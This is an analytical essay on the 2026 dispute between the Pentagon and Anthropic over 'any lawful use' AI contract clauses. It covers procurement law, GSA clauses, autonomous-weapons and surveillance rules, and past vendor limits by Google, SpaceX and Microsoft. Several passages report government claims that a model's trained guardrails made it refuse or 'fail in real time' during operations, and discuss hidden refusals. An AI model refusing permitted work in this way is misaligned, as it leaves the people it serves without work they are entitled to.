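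*AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) read the President's power over federal contracts generously. President Carter had ordered companies with large federal contracts to follow his wage and price guidelines, which were voluntary for everyone else. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order, finding a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency because lower wages and prices would make the government's purchases cheaper. The court added that it was not giving Presidents unlimited authority. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, the same court rejected President Clinton's order on replacement workers, showing that even an order with such a connection fails if it conflicts with another federal law.

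The vaccine cases narrowed the power further. President Biden defended his vaccine requirement for contractors' employees by arguing that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days and finish government work sooner. Three federal appeals courts, the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, ruled against him because they thought the 1949 purchasing law did not let a President manage the health of those employees. The Ninth Circuit upheld the requirement in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), but vacated its decision after Biden revoked the order. In *Nebraska v. Su* (2024), the same court held that the 1949 law did not let a President set a minimum wage for contractors' employees.

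The test does not directly apply to the Department's January order, because Hegseth was directing his own officials, which he can do under the statutes that put him in charge of the Department. The only executive order he cited as policy, Executive Order 14179, calls for American dominance in AI and does not set contract terms. The test would matter if a President ordered every agency to adopt an any-lawful-use clause.

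Such an order would probably pass. Vaccination and wage rules concern how a contractor treats its workers, whereas a use clause defines what the government gets for its money. A model is worth more to an agency that may use it for more tasks. Vendors could reply that the clause drives away good suppliers, making purchasing less efficient, but under *Kahn* a President needs to show only a plausible connection between the order and efficient purchasing.

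### Whether the clause regulates speech

The Constitution also limits what the government can demand in return for a benefit. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may refuse a company a contract for many reasons, but it may not make the company give up constitutional rights to get one. Two Supreme Court cases help show whether an AI clause might violate this doctrine.

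*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned a law that funded private groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad only if they had a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups objected that stating such a policy would make it harder to work with sex workers. The Court ruled for them by six votes to two. It held that Congress may attach conditions that define what its programme pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. The policy requirement did control outside speech, because a group cannot profess a belief while spending federal money and then disclaim it on its own time.

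*Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (*FAIR*, 2006) reached the opposite result. Several law schools had restricted military recruiters to protest the ban on openly gay service members. Congress denied federal funds to universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court unanimously upheld the law because it regulated the schools' conduct and left them free to say what they liked about the military's policy. The Court added that Congress could have required equal access directly under its power to raise armies, so it could also make access a condition of funding.

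A clause that only gives the government permission to use a model for any lawful purpose resembles the requirement in *FAIR*. The vendor has to allow the use but can still criticise autonomous weapons. Anthropic told the California court that removing its limits would "contradict our deeply held values", but the law schools in *FAIR* also had values at stake. The permission covers only what the government is buying, which puts it on the lawful side of the line in *Alliance for Open Society*.

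The speech argument is stronger if the clause requires the vendor to change how the model answers. The trade associations in TechNet's brief accused the Department of "compelling the company to alter its expressive product". They can cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to display as expression. A developer also makes choices when it trains a model to answer some questions and decline others. Courts have not settled whether the answers are the developer's speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech at all. Even if it is, the government can normally specify the content of work it commissions for its own use.

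*Alliance for Open Society* would apply almost exactly if the Department bought only from companies that dropped their usage limits for all customers, or that publicly endorsed autonomous weapons.

In the same paragraph as the use clause, Hegseth's memorandum barred models with ideological "tuning" and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, as a main criterion for choosing suppliers. This requirement is more vulnerable to legal challenge than the use clause. The Department has a legitimate interest in accurate answers, but officials could use such a test to favour companies whose politics they like. The California court did not rule on the claim of viewpoint discrimination. It ruled for Anthropic because the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

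### The civilian clause, from March to October 2026

GSA wrote a detailed version of this requirement for the contracts it manages. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared on 6 March, a week after the President's ban on Anthropic. The clause would have required contractors to give the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have overridden any conflicting policy of the contractor or the company that made the model.

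GSA's draft also barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but it did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor would therefore have had to switch off a separate filter that enforced its policy. The draft was confusing about refusals that come from training, because it prohibited them but excused the vendor from the most obvious way of removing them. An agency and a contractor could still agree to revise the licence when the agency placed a particular order.

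Law firms that advise contractors found several problems with GSA's draft clause. Thompson Hine's *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI* noted that the draft did not define a lawful government purpose. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would be responsible for the developer of the model inside its tool, even though it bought access to the model under standard online terms it could not negotiate. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) objected that GSA had released the clause in a routine update to its catalogue contracts, with very little time for comments, instead of through normal rulemaking. GSA then extended the comment deadline to 3 April.

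GSA responded to the objections with a new draft, published in the Federal Register on 17 June and open for comment until 3 August. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) found that the draft dropped the any-lawful-purpose licence. It would let the government use a model only for the purposes and work defined in the contract, and only with its commercially available features. The draft also dropped the ban on refusals based on vendor policy, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but still wanted a clearer scope and more time to comply (PSC, 2026). Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reported that companies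 including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had further complaints, mostly about open-source models and political neutrality.

GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, the same method the Department used to rewrite its supplement. It took effect on 19 October, although contracting officers could use it earlier, and GSA has promised formal rulemaking later. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the changes since June, which do not include a return of the any-lawful-purpose licence. The clause also no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments" and instead requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to ensure that a model answers factual questions accurately and objectively.

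The final clause still gives the government considerable control. The government can test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can stop using it at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause also still prevails over conflicting vendor terms. But usage limits now conflict with it less often. If an agency buys a model to summarise benefit claims, for example, a ban on autonomous weapons does not restrict the use the agency paid for.

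GSA's civilian clause does not govern contracts that the Department signs for itself. But the Department can also buy through GSA's catalogue, and those contracts would contain the clause. To get any-lawful-use rights in them, the Department would have to negotiate an addition.

### What happens to a typical usage policy

Suppose a company sells the Department a model under a usage policy with eight common terms. Suppose also that the contract has a clause that lets the government use the model for any lawful purpose and overrides any conflicting vendor policy.

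| Term in the vendor's policy | Effect of the clause | What still restricts the government |
|---|---|---|
| No illegal uses | Stays | The law itself |
| No weapons that select and attack targets on their own | Falls | The law of war and Directive 3000.09 |
| No mass surveillance of Americans | Falls wherever the surveillance is lawful | The Fourth Amendment and surveillance statutes |
| No offensive cyber operations | Falls for authorised operations | The laws on military cyber operations |
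| A person must review decisions with serious consequences | Falls | Any law that requires review of that kind of decision |
| No using the model's answers to train a competing model | Depends on the wording | Intellectual property law |
| The vendor may suspend customers who break the policy | Falls for lawful uses | The rest of the contract |
| Limits on the volume of requests, and security rules | Stay | The rest of the contract |

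The clause removes terms that limit what the AI may be used for and leaves those about how the vendor delivers the service. Removing some of these limits would make little difference in practice. By January 2026, for example, Anthropic's policy for the Department already allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

The surveillance term is the clearest example of what a vendor gives up. No general federal statute forbids government agencies from buying records about Americans, such as phone locations, from commercial data brokers. Analysts could once study only a small part of what they bought, but a model could combine the records of millions of people, and this might be legal. Such use would breach a contract that included the vendor's policy, but the vendor would have no ground for complaint under the "any lawful use" clause.

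The clause would leave the model's trained refusals in place. If those refusals interfered with the Department's work, it could switch to another model or pay the vendor for a version that refuses less.

The clause could also create a new liability for vendors. Under the standard terms for commercial purchases, a contractor warrants that its product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. If that purpose is "any lawful use", the Department could argue that the vendor has guaranteed the model for targeting as well as for paperwork. A careful vendor would therefore try to replace its old prohibition with a disclaimer saying it has not found the model reliable enough to control weapons. The Department could still use the model in a weapon, but having been warned, it would have a weaker claim against the vendor if the model failed.

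## The Pentagon–Anthropic negotiations and the argument from trust

When Hegseth issued his January order, the Department had been pressing Anthropic for about four months to accept the same term. The fullest account of the talks is the August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which draws on the negotiators' emails and on sworn statements from both sides. Amodei negotiated for Anthropic, and Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, for the Department.

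### From the first demand to the deadline

The Department had used Claude Gov since March 2025 on terms that already included the two bans. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the Department did not object to them. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Department's security agency gave the company a Top Secret clearance while those terms were in force.

The disagreement began in September 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage limit and to make Claude available to the Department, its contractors and their subcontractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic would not drop the two bans.

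The emails in the court record begin on 4 December. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei kept his position and on 15 January sent a long explanation of the limits he proposed, which he said came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He added that he was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations.

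Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He told Amodei that "there is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". In another email, he mentioned the threats facing the country and asked Anthropic to trust the Department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Government lawyers later cited that email as a sign that the Department had begun to distrust Anthropic, but the California court pointed out that Michael had been asking Anthropic to trust the Department.

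By February both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against democratic governments abusing AI, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Hegseth said the Department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The private emails stayed polite. On 15 February Amodei wrote to Michael that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal drafts, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

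Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth brought his deputy, Steve Feinberg, as well as Michael and the Department's top lawyer. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

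Hegseth ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

The two sides kept trading drafts. Amodei told Michael that the Department's language seemed to "completely remove our redlines", and Anthropic said publicly that the last version made "virtually no progress", as Fortune (2026) reported. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. Michael responded on social media by calling Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" who wanted to control the military personally.

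### The missile question and the Maduro operation

Two episodes during the talks became important to the government's case, and the two sides describe both of them differently.

In early December Michael asked Amodei to suppose that missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. Michael later swore that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. In his memorandum justifying the supply chain designation, he called this a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

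Anthropic denied that it had asked for such a role, and said at the time that it had already agreed to let the Department use Claude for missile defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) called the two accounts "starkly different". The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

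Even by Michael's account, Anthropic was offering exceptions to a ban. But an officer who must call a company before intercepting a missile is still asking for permission. If Amodei gave the answer Michael described, Michael had good reason to be alarmed. The call could only have settled what the contract allowed, however, because Anthropic had no control over a model already running on the Department's systems.

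The other episode concerns the January 2026 operation in which US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) described reports that Anthropic had raised concerns about the use of Claude in the raid. According to Michael's sworn account, an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had commented to a company that supplies the Department with operational software, questioning whether the use was proper. Press reports identified the company as Palantir. When Hegseth brought up the claim at the February meeting, Amodei replied that Anthropic had raised no such concerns and had discussed only routine matters with Palantir. He also assured the Department, before it imposed any penalty, that Anthropic did not object to the use.

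The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation. The California court described the episode as a single comment with no known consequence, but the D.C. Circuit majority described a dispute over "whether the contractual prohibitions barred the use of Claude" in an overseas operation, which left the Department unsure that the model would work when needed. The majority's description is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, in which he called the use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. A commander could reasonably dislike a supplier asking about an operation, but asking is weak evidence that the supplier would interfere.

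### The case for trusting the Department

The most persuasive part of the Department's argument is about democratic legitimacy. The armed forces must obey Congress's laws and take orders from a President whom voters can remove, while nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth said that the President and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Fortune reported that Sean Parnell, the Department's spokesman, said the Department would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same point about operational control in a post that Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quoted.

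Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, gave a more careful version for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objected to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He argued that a vendor that can withhold or restrict an essential technology creates a risk for the military even if it does not intend sabotage.

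Combat makes this risk worse because no contract can anticipate every emergency. Terms such as "mass surveillance" also have no settled legal meaning, so an officer would have to guess how the company interprets them. The Department also wanted to be able to switch between models. Michael said he wanted to give all vendors "the same exact terms because I need redundancy", according to Fortune. If one model failed during an operation, a backup with different limits might be unable to take over all its work.

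Michael wanted vendors to accept the rule that soldiers already follow. A soldier may refuse an unlawful order but must carry out a lawful one, even if he or she thinks it unwise. On this view, a software company is asking for more freedom than the people who risk their lives have.

Government lawyers also argued that the Department could not trust the model itself. Sharon Swingle, who represented the government at the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, told the judges that Claude's guardrails had made it "fail in real time" without warning, Space War reported. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document setting out the values and principles it should act on. According to Semafor, Michael said that if those principles gave the model a "policy bias", he did not want Lockheed Martin using it to design weapons, but he had no objection to Boeing using it for commercial jets.

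The argument from democratic legitimacy is right that an appointed Secretary who answers to an elected President has a much better claim to direct the military than a company does. Officials also face scrutiny that private executives largely escape. For example, The Next Web notes that Michael's financial disclosures showed he held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

But it doesn't follow that a particular company must supply the tools. Anthropic had made no commitment like the one soldiers make to military discipline when they enlist. The Department also remained free to do the same thing with another model, so Anthropic's refusal was not a veto in the ordinary sense. Amodei offered to help the Department change vendors and publicly promised to keep Claude available on his proposed terms until the switch was complete.

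The offer did not fully solve the problem. Michael acknowledged that Claude was "deeply embedded" in the Department, which later gave itself six months to replace it. During those months, an officer might have no equally good model for a task that Anthropic's terms forbade. The Department therefore had a fair complaint about dependence, but it had chosen to build Claude into its work while the contract contained both limits, and it could have arranged a second supplier earlier.

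Hidden refusals are also a legitimate worry, but an any-lawful-use clause does little to prevent them, because the model keeps its trained refusals whatever contract its developer signs. Government lawyers acknowledged this limit when they told the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". They also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque AI model. These are reasons to test every vendor's model thoroughly before relying on it.

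### Anthropic's reasons for the two limits

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to fully autonomous weapons because frontier models "are simply not reliable enough" to control them. An error could kill American troops or civilians. He did not oppose autonomous weapons on principle. He called partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on improving reliability, but according to Amodei the Department did not accept.

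This objection could disappear as the technology improves. Anthropic is well placed to raise it because it knows more than its customers about how Claude fails. But the people who build a weapon and plan its use know more about the conditions it would have to work in. Anthropic's expertise therefore supports a strong warning and a right to refuse to take part more than it supports a claim to know what every future weapon could safely do.

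Amodei argued that surveillance law was out of date because it lets the government buy Americans' records without a warrant, and AI can now combine those records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". In an email to Michael, he also raised the concern that Claude might be unreliable and gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

Better models would reduce the risk of collecting too much by accident, but they would make deliberate surveillance more powerful. The main argument for the surveillance limit is therefore about what the government should be allowed to do, which is ordinarily a question for Congress. The Department could more fairly accuse Anthropic here of substituting its own policy for the law. Anthropic answered that it was not asking to set national policy, only declining to provide one product for one purpose.

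Parnell said during the dispute that the Department had no interest in either use, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. If he was right, the limits would have barely restricted the Department, and Anthropic would have gained little from them. How much the limits mattered depends on what the law forbids.

### What the rules require of autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and the version in force during the talks is from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Besides its general requirement of human judgment, the directive requires the Department to test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop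 or ask the operator for instructions.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields them. Michael, as Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is one of the three at the development stage. Some weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks under human supervision are exempt, among others. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

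Under the law of war, commanders must also distinguish soldiers from civilians, and must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Commanders can't transfer these duties to software. But the United States has not joined any treaty that bans autonomous weapons as such.

The Department therefore had a good answer to Anthropic's worry about reliability. If Claude was as unreliable as Amodei believed, a weapon that depended on it should have failed the tests. Anthropic's limit would have mattered in practice mainly if the Department's testers were more confident in Claude than Anthropic was, or if an official waived the review.

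The limit would also have mattered if the Department weakened the directive. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that the Department could do this by itself. The Department has a reason not to do so lightly, since commanders do not want weapons that attack their own troops. But Hegseth wrote in his January memorandum that moving too slowly is the greater danger, and a Secretary who thinks so might accept more risk than the 2023 directive allows.

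### What the law allows in surveillance of Americans

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to search a home or read private messages. Courts have given much less protection to information that people share with a business, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location records. It held that police conducted a search when they obtained at least a week of a suspect's records from a phone company, and that they generally needed a warrant.

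*Carpenter* was about records that the government had compelled a company to hand over. The Court did not address purchases, and it said it was not considering collection for national security. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Department, told Congress it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for buying commercially available location data.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) controls wiretapping and similar surveillance inside the United States for intelligence purposes. To target an American there, an agency normally has to persuade a special court that the person is probably an agent of a foreign power. Under Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, agencies can collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate order for each target. This includes messages those foreigners exchange with Americans,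 and analysts can search the collected messages for an American's name under certain conditions. A proposal to require a warrant for such searches failed in the House of Representatives in April 2024 by a vote of 212 to 212.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers much of the intelligence work that FISA does not. Under the order, agencies may collect information about Americans only under procedures that the agency's head issues and the Attorney General approves. The Department's procedures, in a 2016 manual, require officials to consider the effect on privacy before they collect large amounts of data about Americans. But they count anything the public can buy as "publicly available", which makes it easier to collect.

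These rules leave a gap for purchased data. A separate federal law prevents phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, but it doesn't cover data brokers that get similar information from phone apps. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

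Parnell's claim that mass surveillance is illegal is therefore only partly correct. The Department cannot legally tap the phones of millions of Americans, but buying their location histories and having a model look for patterns in them may well be legal. Government lawyers might not call this surveillance, since FISA's definition of electronic surveillance does not normally include buying data from a broker. So the two sides could have agreed to ban "unlawful surveillance" and still meant different things by it.

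Some analysis of purchased data is harmless or useful. For example, the Department might check whether a foreign intelligence service could use phone data to follow American troops. Amodei wrote that Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but a vague ban on mass surveillance could discourage that work. A contract would need to define the banned activity precisely, perhaps by the number of Americans involved and the purpose of the analysis.

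### Who can change what is lawful

A vendor that signs an any-lawful-use clause accepts today's legal rules and whatever replaces them during the contract. The executive branch, which is the vendor's customer, controls many of those rules.

| Rule | Who can change it | Whether Congress must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense | No, but the Department must notify the defence committees within 30 days |
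| Law-of-war treaties | The President, by agreement with other countries | The Senate must consent to a new treaty |
| Fourth Amendment | The Supreme Court, by reinterpreting it, or a constitutional amendment | Not for a reinterpretation |
| FISA | Congress | Yes |
| Executive Order 12333 | The President | No |
| The Department's intelligence manual | The Secretary of Defense, with the Attorney General's approval | No |
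| Freedom to buy data from brokers | Agencies can limit their own purchases, and Congress can ban them | Only for a ban in statute |

The executive branch is also usually the first to decide what existing rules mean, and when a programme is secret, outsiders may be unable to object for years. From 2006 the National Security Agency, part of the Department, collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a law about business records. Judges of the FISA court repeatedly approved the programme in secret. The public learned of it in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress replaced it with a narrower system.

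Defenders of the Department can point out that elected lawmakers and independent judges, not a company's usage policy, eventually corrected the mistake. But for about nine years, officials acting in good faith believed the programme was lawful. A phone company that relied on their assurances would have helped them do something the law did not permit. An AI vendor has similar reason to want more than an assurance, especially for classified work it cannot see.

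A usage limit is a poor substitute for legislation because it binds only one company's product and the company can drop it at any time. Alan Rozenshtein, quoted by ASIS International, argued that Anthropic "would likely be far more comfortable" selling to the military if Congress had set rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Until Congress does so, the trust Michael asked for has to extend to future officials.

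## Suppliers that have limited military use: Google, SpaceX and Microsoft

The Department also had to decide how far it could trust its suppliers, especially whether one might withhold its product when the military needed it. Google, SpaceX and Microsoft had all limited a military customer's use of their technology before the dispute with Anthropic. The effects on those customers varied widely. Google gave notice and let a contract run out, while SpaceX and Microsoft could switch off a service they were still running.

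### Google and Project Maven

The Department started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. Google supplied tools that helped analysts pick out objects in drone footage, under a contract it signed that September, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Reporters revealed the contract in March 2018. Google employees then wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the work and promise that the company would never "build warfare technology", The Washington Times (2018) reported. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the contract and at least 13 resigned, according to Firstpost.

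On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would complete the contract and let it lapse in March 2019, which gave the Department nine months to find a replacement. Accounts differ on what she promised about later work. According to a staff email quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018), she ruled out "similar DoD contracts", but The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had made no commitment to avoid other military AI work. A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" but still allowed military work in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

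When Google left Project Maven, the Department still had the project's main support contractor, ECS Federal, which had worked on it since September 2017, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft began similar work on aerial footage in 2019 for about $30 million, and Amazon in 2020 for about $20 million. Both were subcontractors to ECS, and their subcontracts do not mention Maven by name, according to ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit*.

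Many accounts, including The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019), name Palantir as Google's successor. Poulson questions this in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, because public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft went on to do. The Department had no legal right to a renewal from Google, but the project grew without one. According to Lawfare, Maven's software reportedly supported American operations in Iran and Venezuela in the first half of 2026. No public evidence shows that Google's departure interrupted any operation.

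In February 2025, Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public AI principles, along with the rest of the passage on applications it would not pursue (Bloomberg Law, *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles*, 2025). Google's *Responsible AI* said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security". The company now promises to weigh benefits against risks and to stay consistent with international law. In 2026 it signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon, and *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) found that employees seemed to have little leverage this time. A limit that exists only in company policy can disappear when the managers or the market change, so it is weak protection for people who want the limit, and one refusal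 is a poor guide to whether a company will refuse the military later.

### SpaceX and Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's armed forces have relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, since shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. They use it to communicate, fly drones and aim artillery. SpaceX runs the satellites, decides where the terminals will work, and can disable individual terminals remotely.

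In the best-known episode, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in Crimea, in September 2022. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, said Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that Starlink had never been active there and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it. CNN and the Washington Post corrected their reports, according to Snopes (2023). Isaacson also accepted the correction, in a statement quoted in Computing's *Musk 'switched off Starlink in Ukraine over nuclear fears'*. He said the Ukrainians had wrongly thought they had coverage all the way to Crimea, and that Musk had refused to extend it because he thought the attack would cause a major war.

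Some Ukrainians who took part still say that Musk cut them off. In Euromaidan Press' *UP*, one recalls that the boats were 70 kilometres from a Russian frigate when the connection failed. The two accounts may describe the same event, since a crew steering a boat by satellite could not easily tell whether it had left the coverage area or SpaceX had shut the service down. In both accounts, Musk turned down an urgent request during the operation. When the Ukrainians looked for another way to restore the link, they were told that Starlink was a private company and nobody could pressure it.

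Musk later said he had also refused because American sanctions barred SpaceX from offering service in Crimea without the US government's approval. He said he would have turned it on if President Biden had ordered him to. If so, the US government could have settled the matter, but Ukraine had made its request to SpaceX.

An episode in the Kherson region the same month is stronger evidence for the Department's fear. Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025), a Reuters article from July 2025, cites three people familiar with the order who said Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas that Ukrainian troops were trying to recapture. SpaceX staff disabled at least a hundred terminals, and the loss of communications disrupted a plan to surround Russian troops at Beryslav, according to Brovko, in *Reuters*. Semafor's *Musk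 reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) reports that surveillance drones went dark and artillery units struggled to aim.

SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate without saying which part was wrong. The report relies on unnamed sources, but they gave specific details. The damage was temporary, since Ukraine had retaken all of the region west of the Dnipro by 11 November, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*. But if the report is right, one executive disrupted an offensive without warning, and the army affected could only ask him to reconsider. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

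The United States responded by buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which the Department confirmed in June 2023 without disclosing the terms. That September the Space Force signed a contract worth up to $70 million for Starshield, SpaceX's service for government customers. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said around the same time that the military could not rely on a commercial system without assurances that it would be available in wartime. Musk wrote that the government would own Starshield and the Space Force would control it, while Starlink remained civilian. But under the 2023 contract, the Space Force bought service over the ordinary Starlink satellites, which SpaceX still operated. The Department had a promise from SpaceX that it could enforce in court or by threatening the company's other government business, but it did not control whether the service stayed on.

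### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is an Israeli intelligence unit that intercepts communications, much like the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and Local Call, reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects.

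Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Some of the data may have belonged to other units. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the recordings had helped officers plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft said it had not known that its customer was using Azure to monitor civilians.

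Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring and found no breach of its terms. After the August report it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the new allegations. The investigators studied Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages without opening the customer's files. They found evidence supporting parts of the report, including Israel's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith 2025) that the company had disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments. A vendor may therefore need a leak to discover that a customer has broken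 its terms, even when the vendor runs the servers.

According to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, a Microsoft executive had told Israel's defence ministry of the decision late the previous week. But Unit 8200 appears to have already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* reported that Israeli military officials said the unit had backed up its data and lost nothing. The officials had reason to play down the damage, but their claim is plausible because the unit had seven weeks of public warning.

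The longer-term effect was on Microsoft's business. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that by May 2026 Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google, and that both sides wanted to renew Microsoft's contract on a smaller scale. In June Microsoft published its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in which it stood by its findings and promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them.

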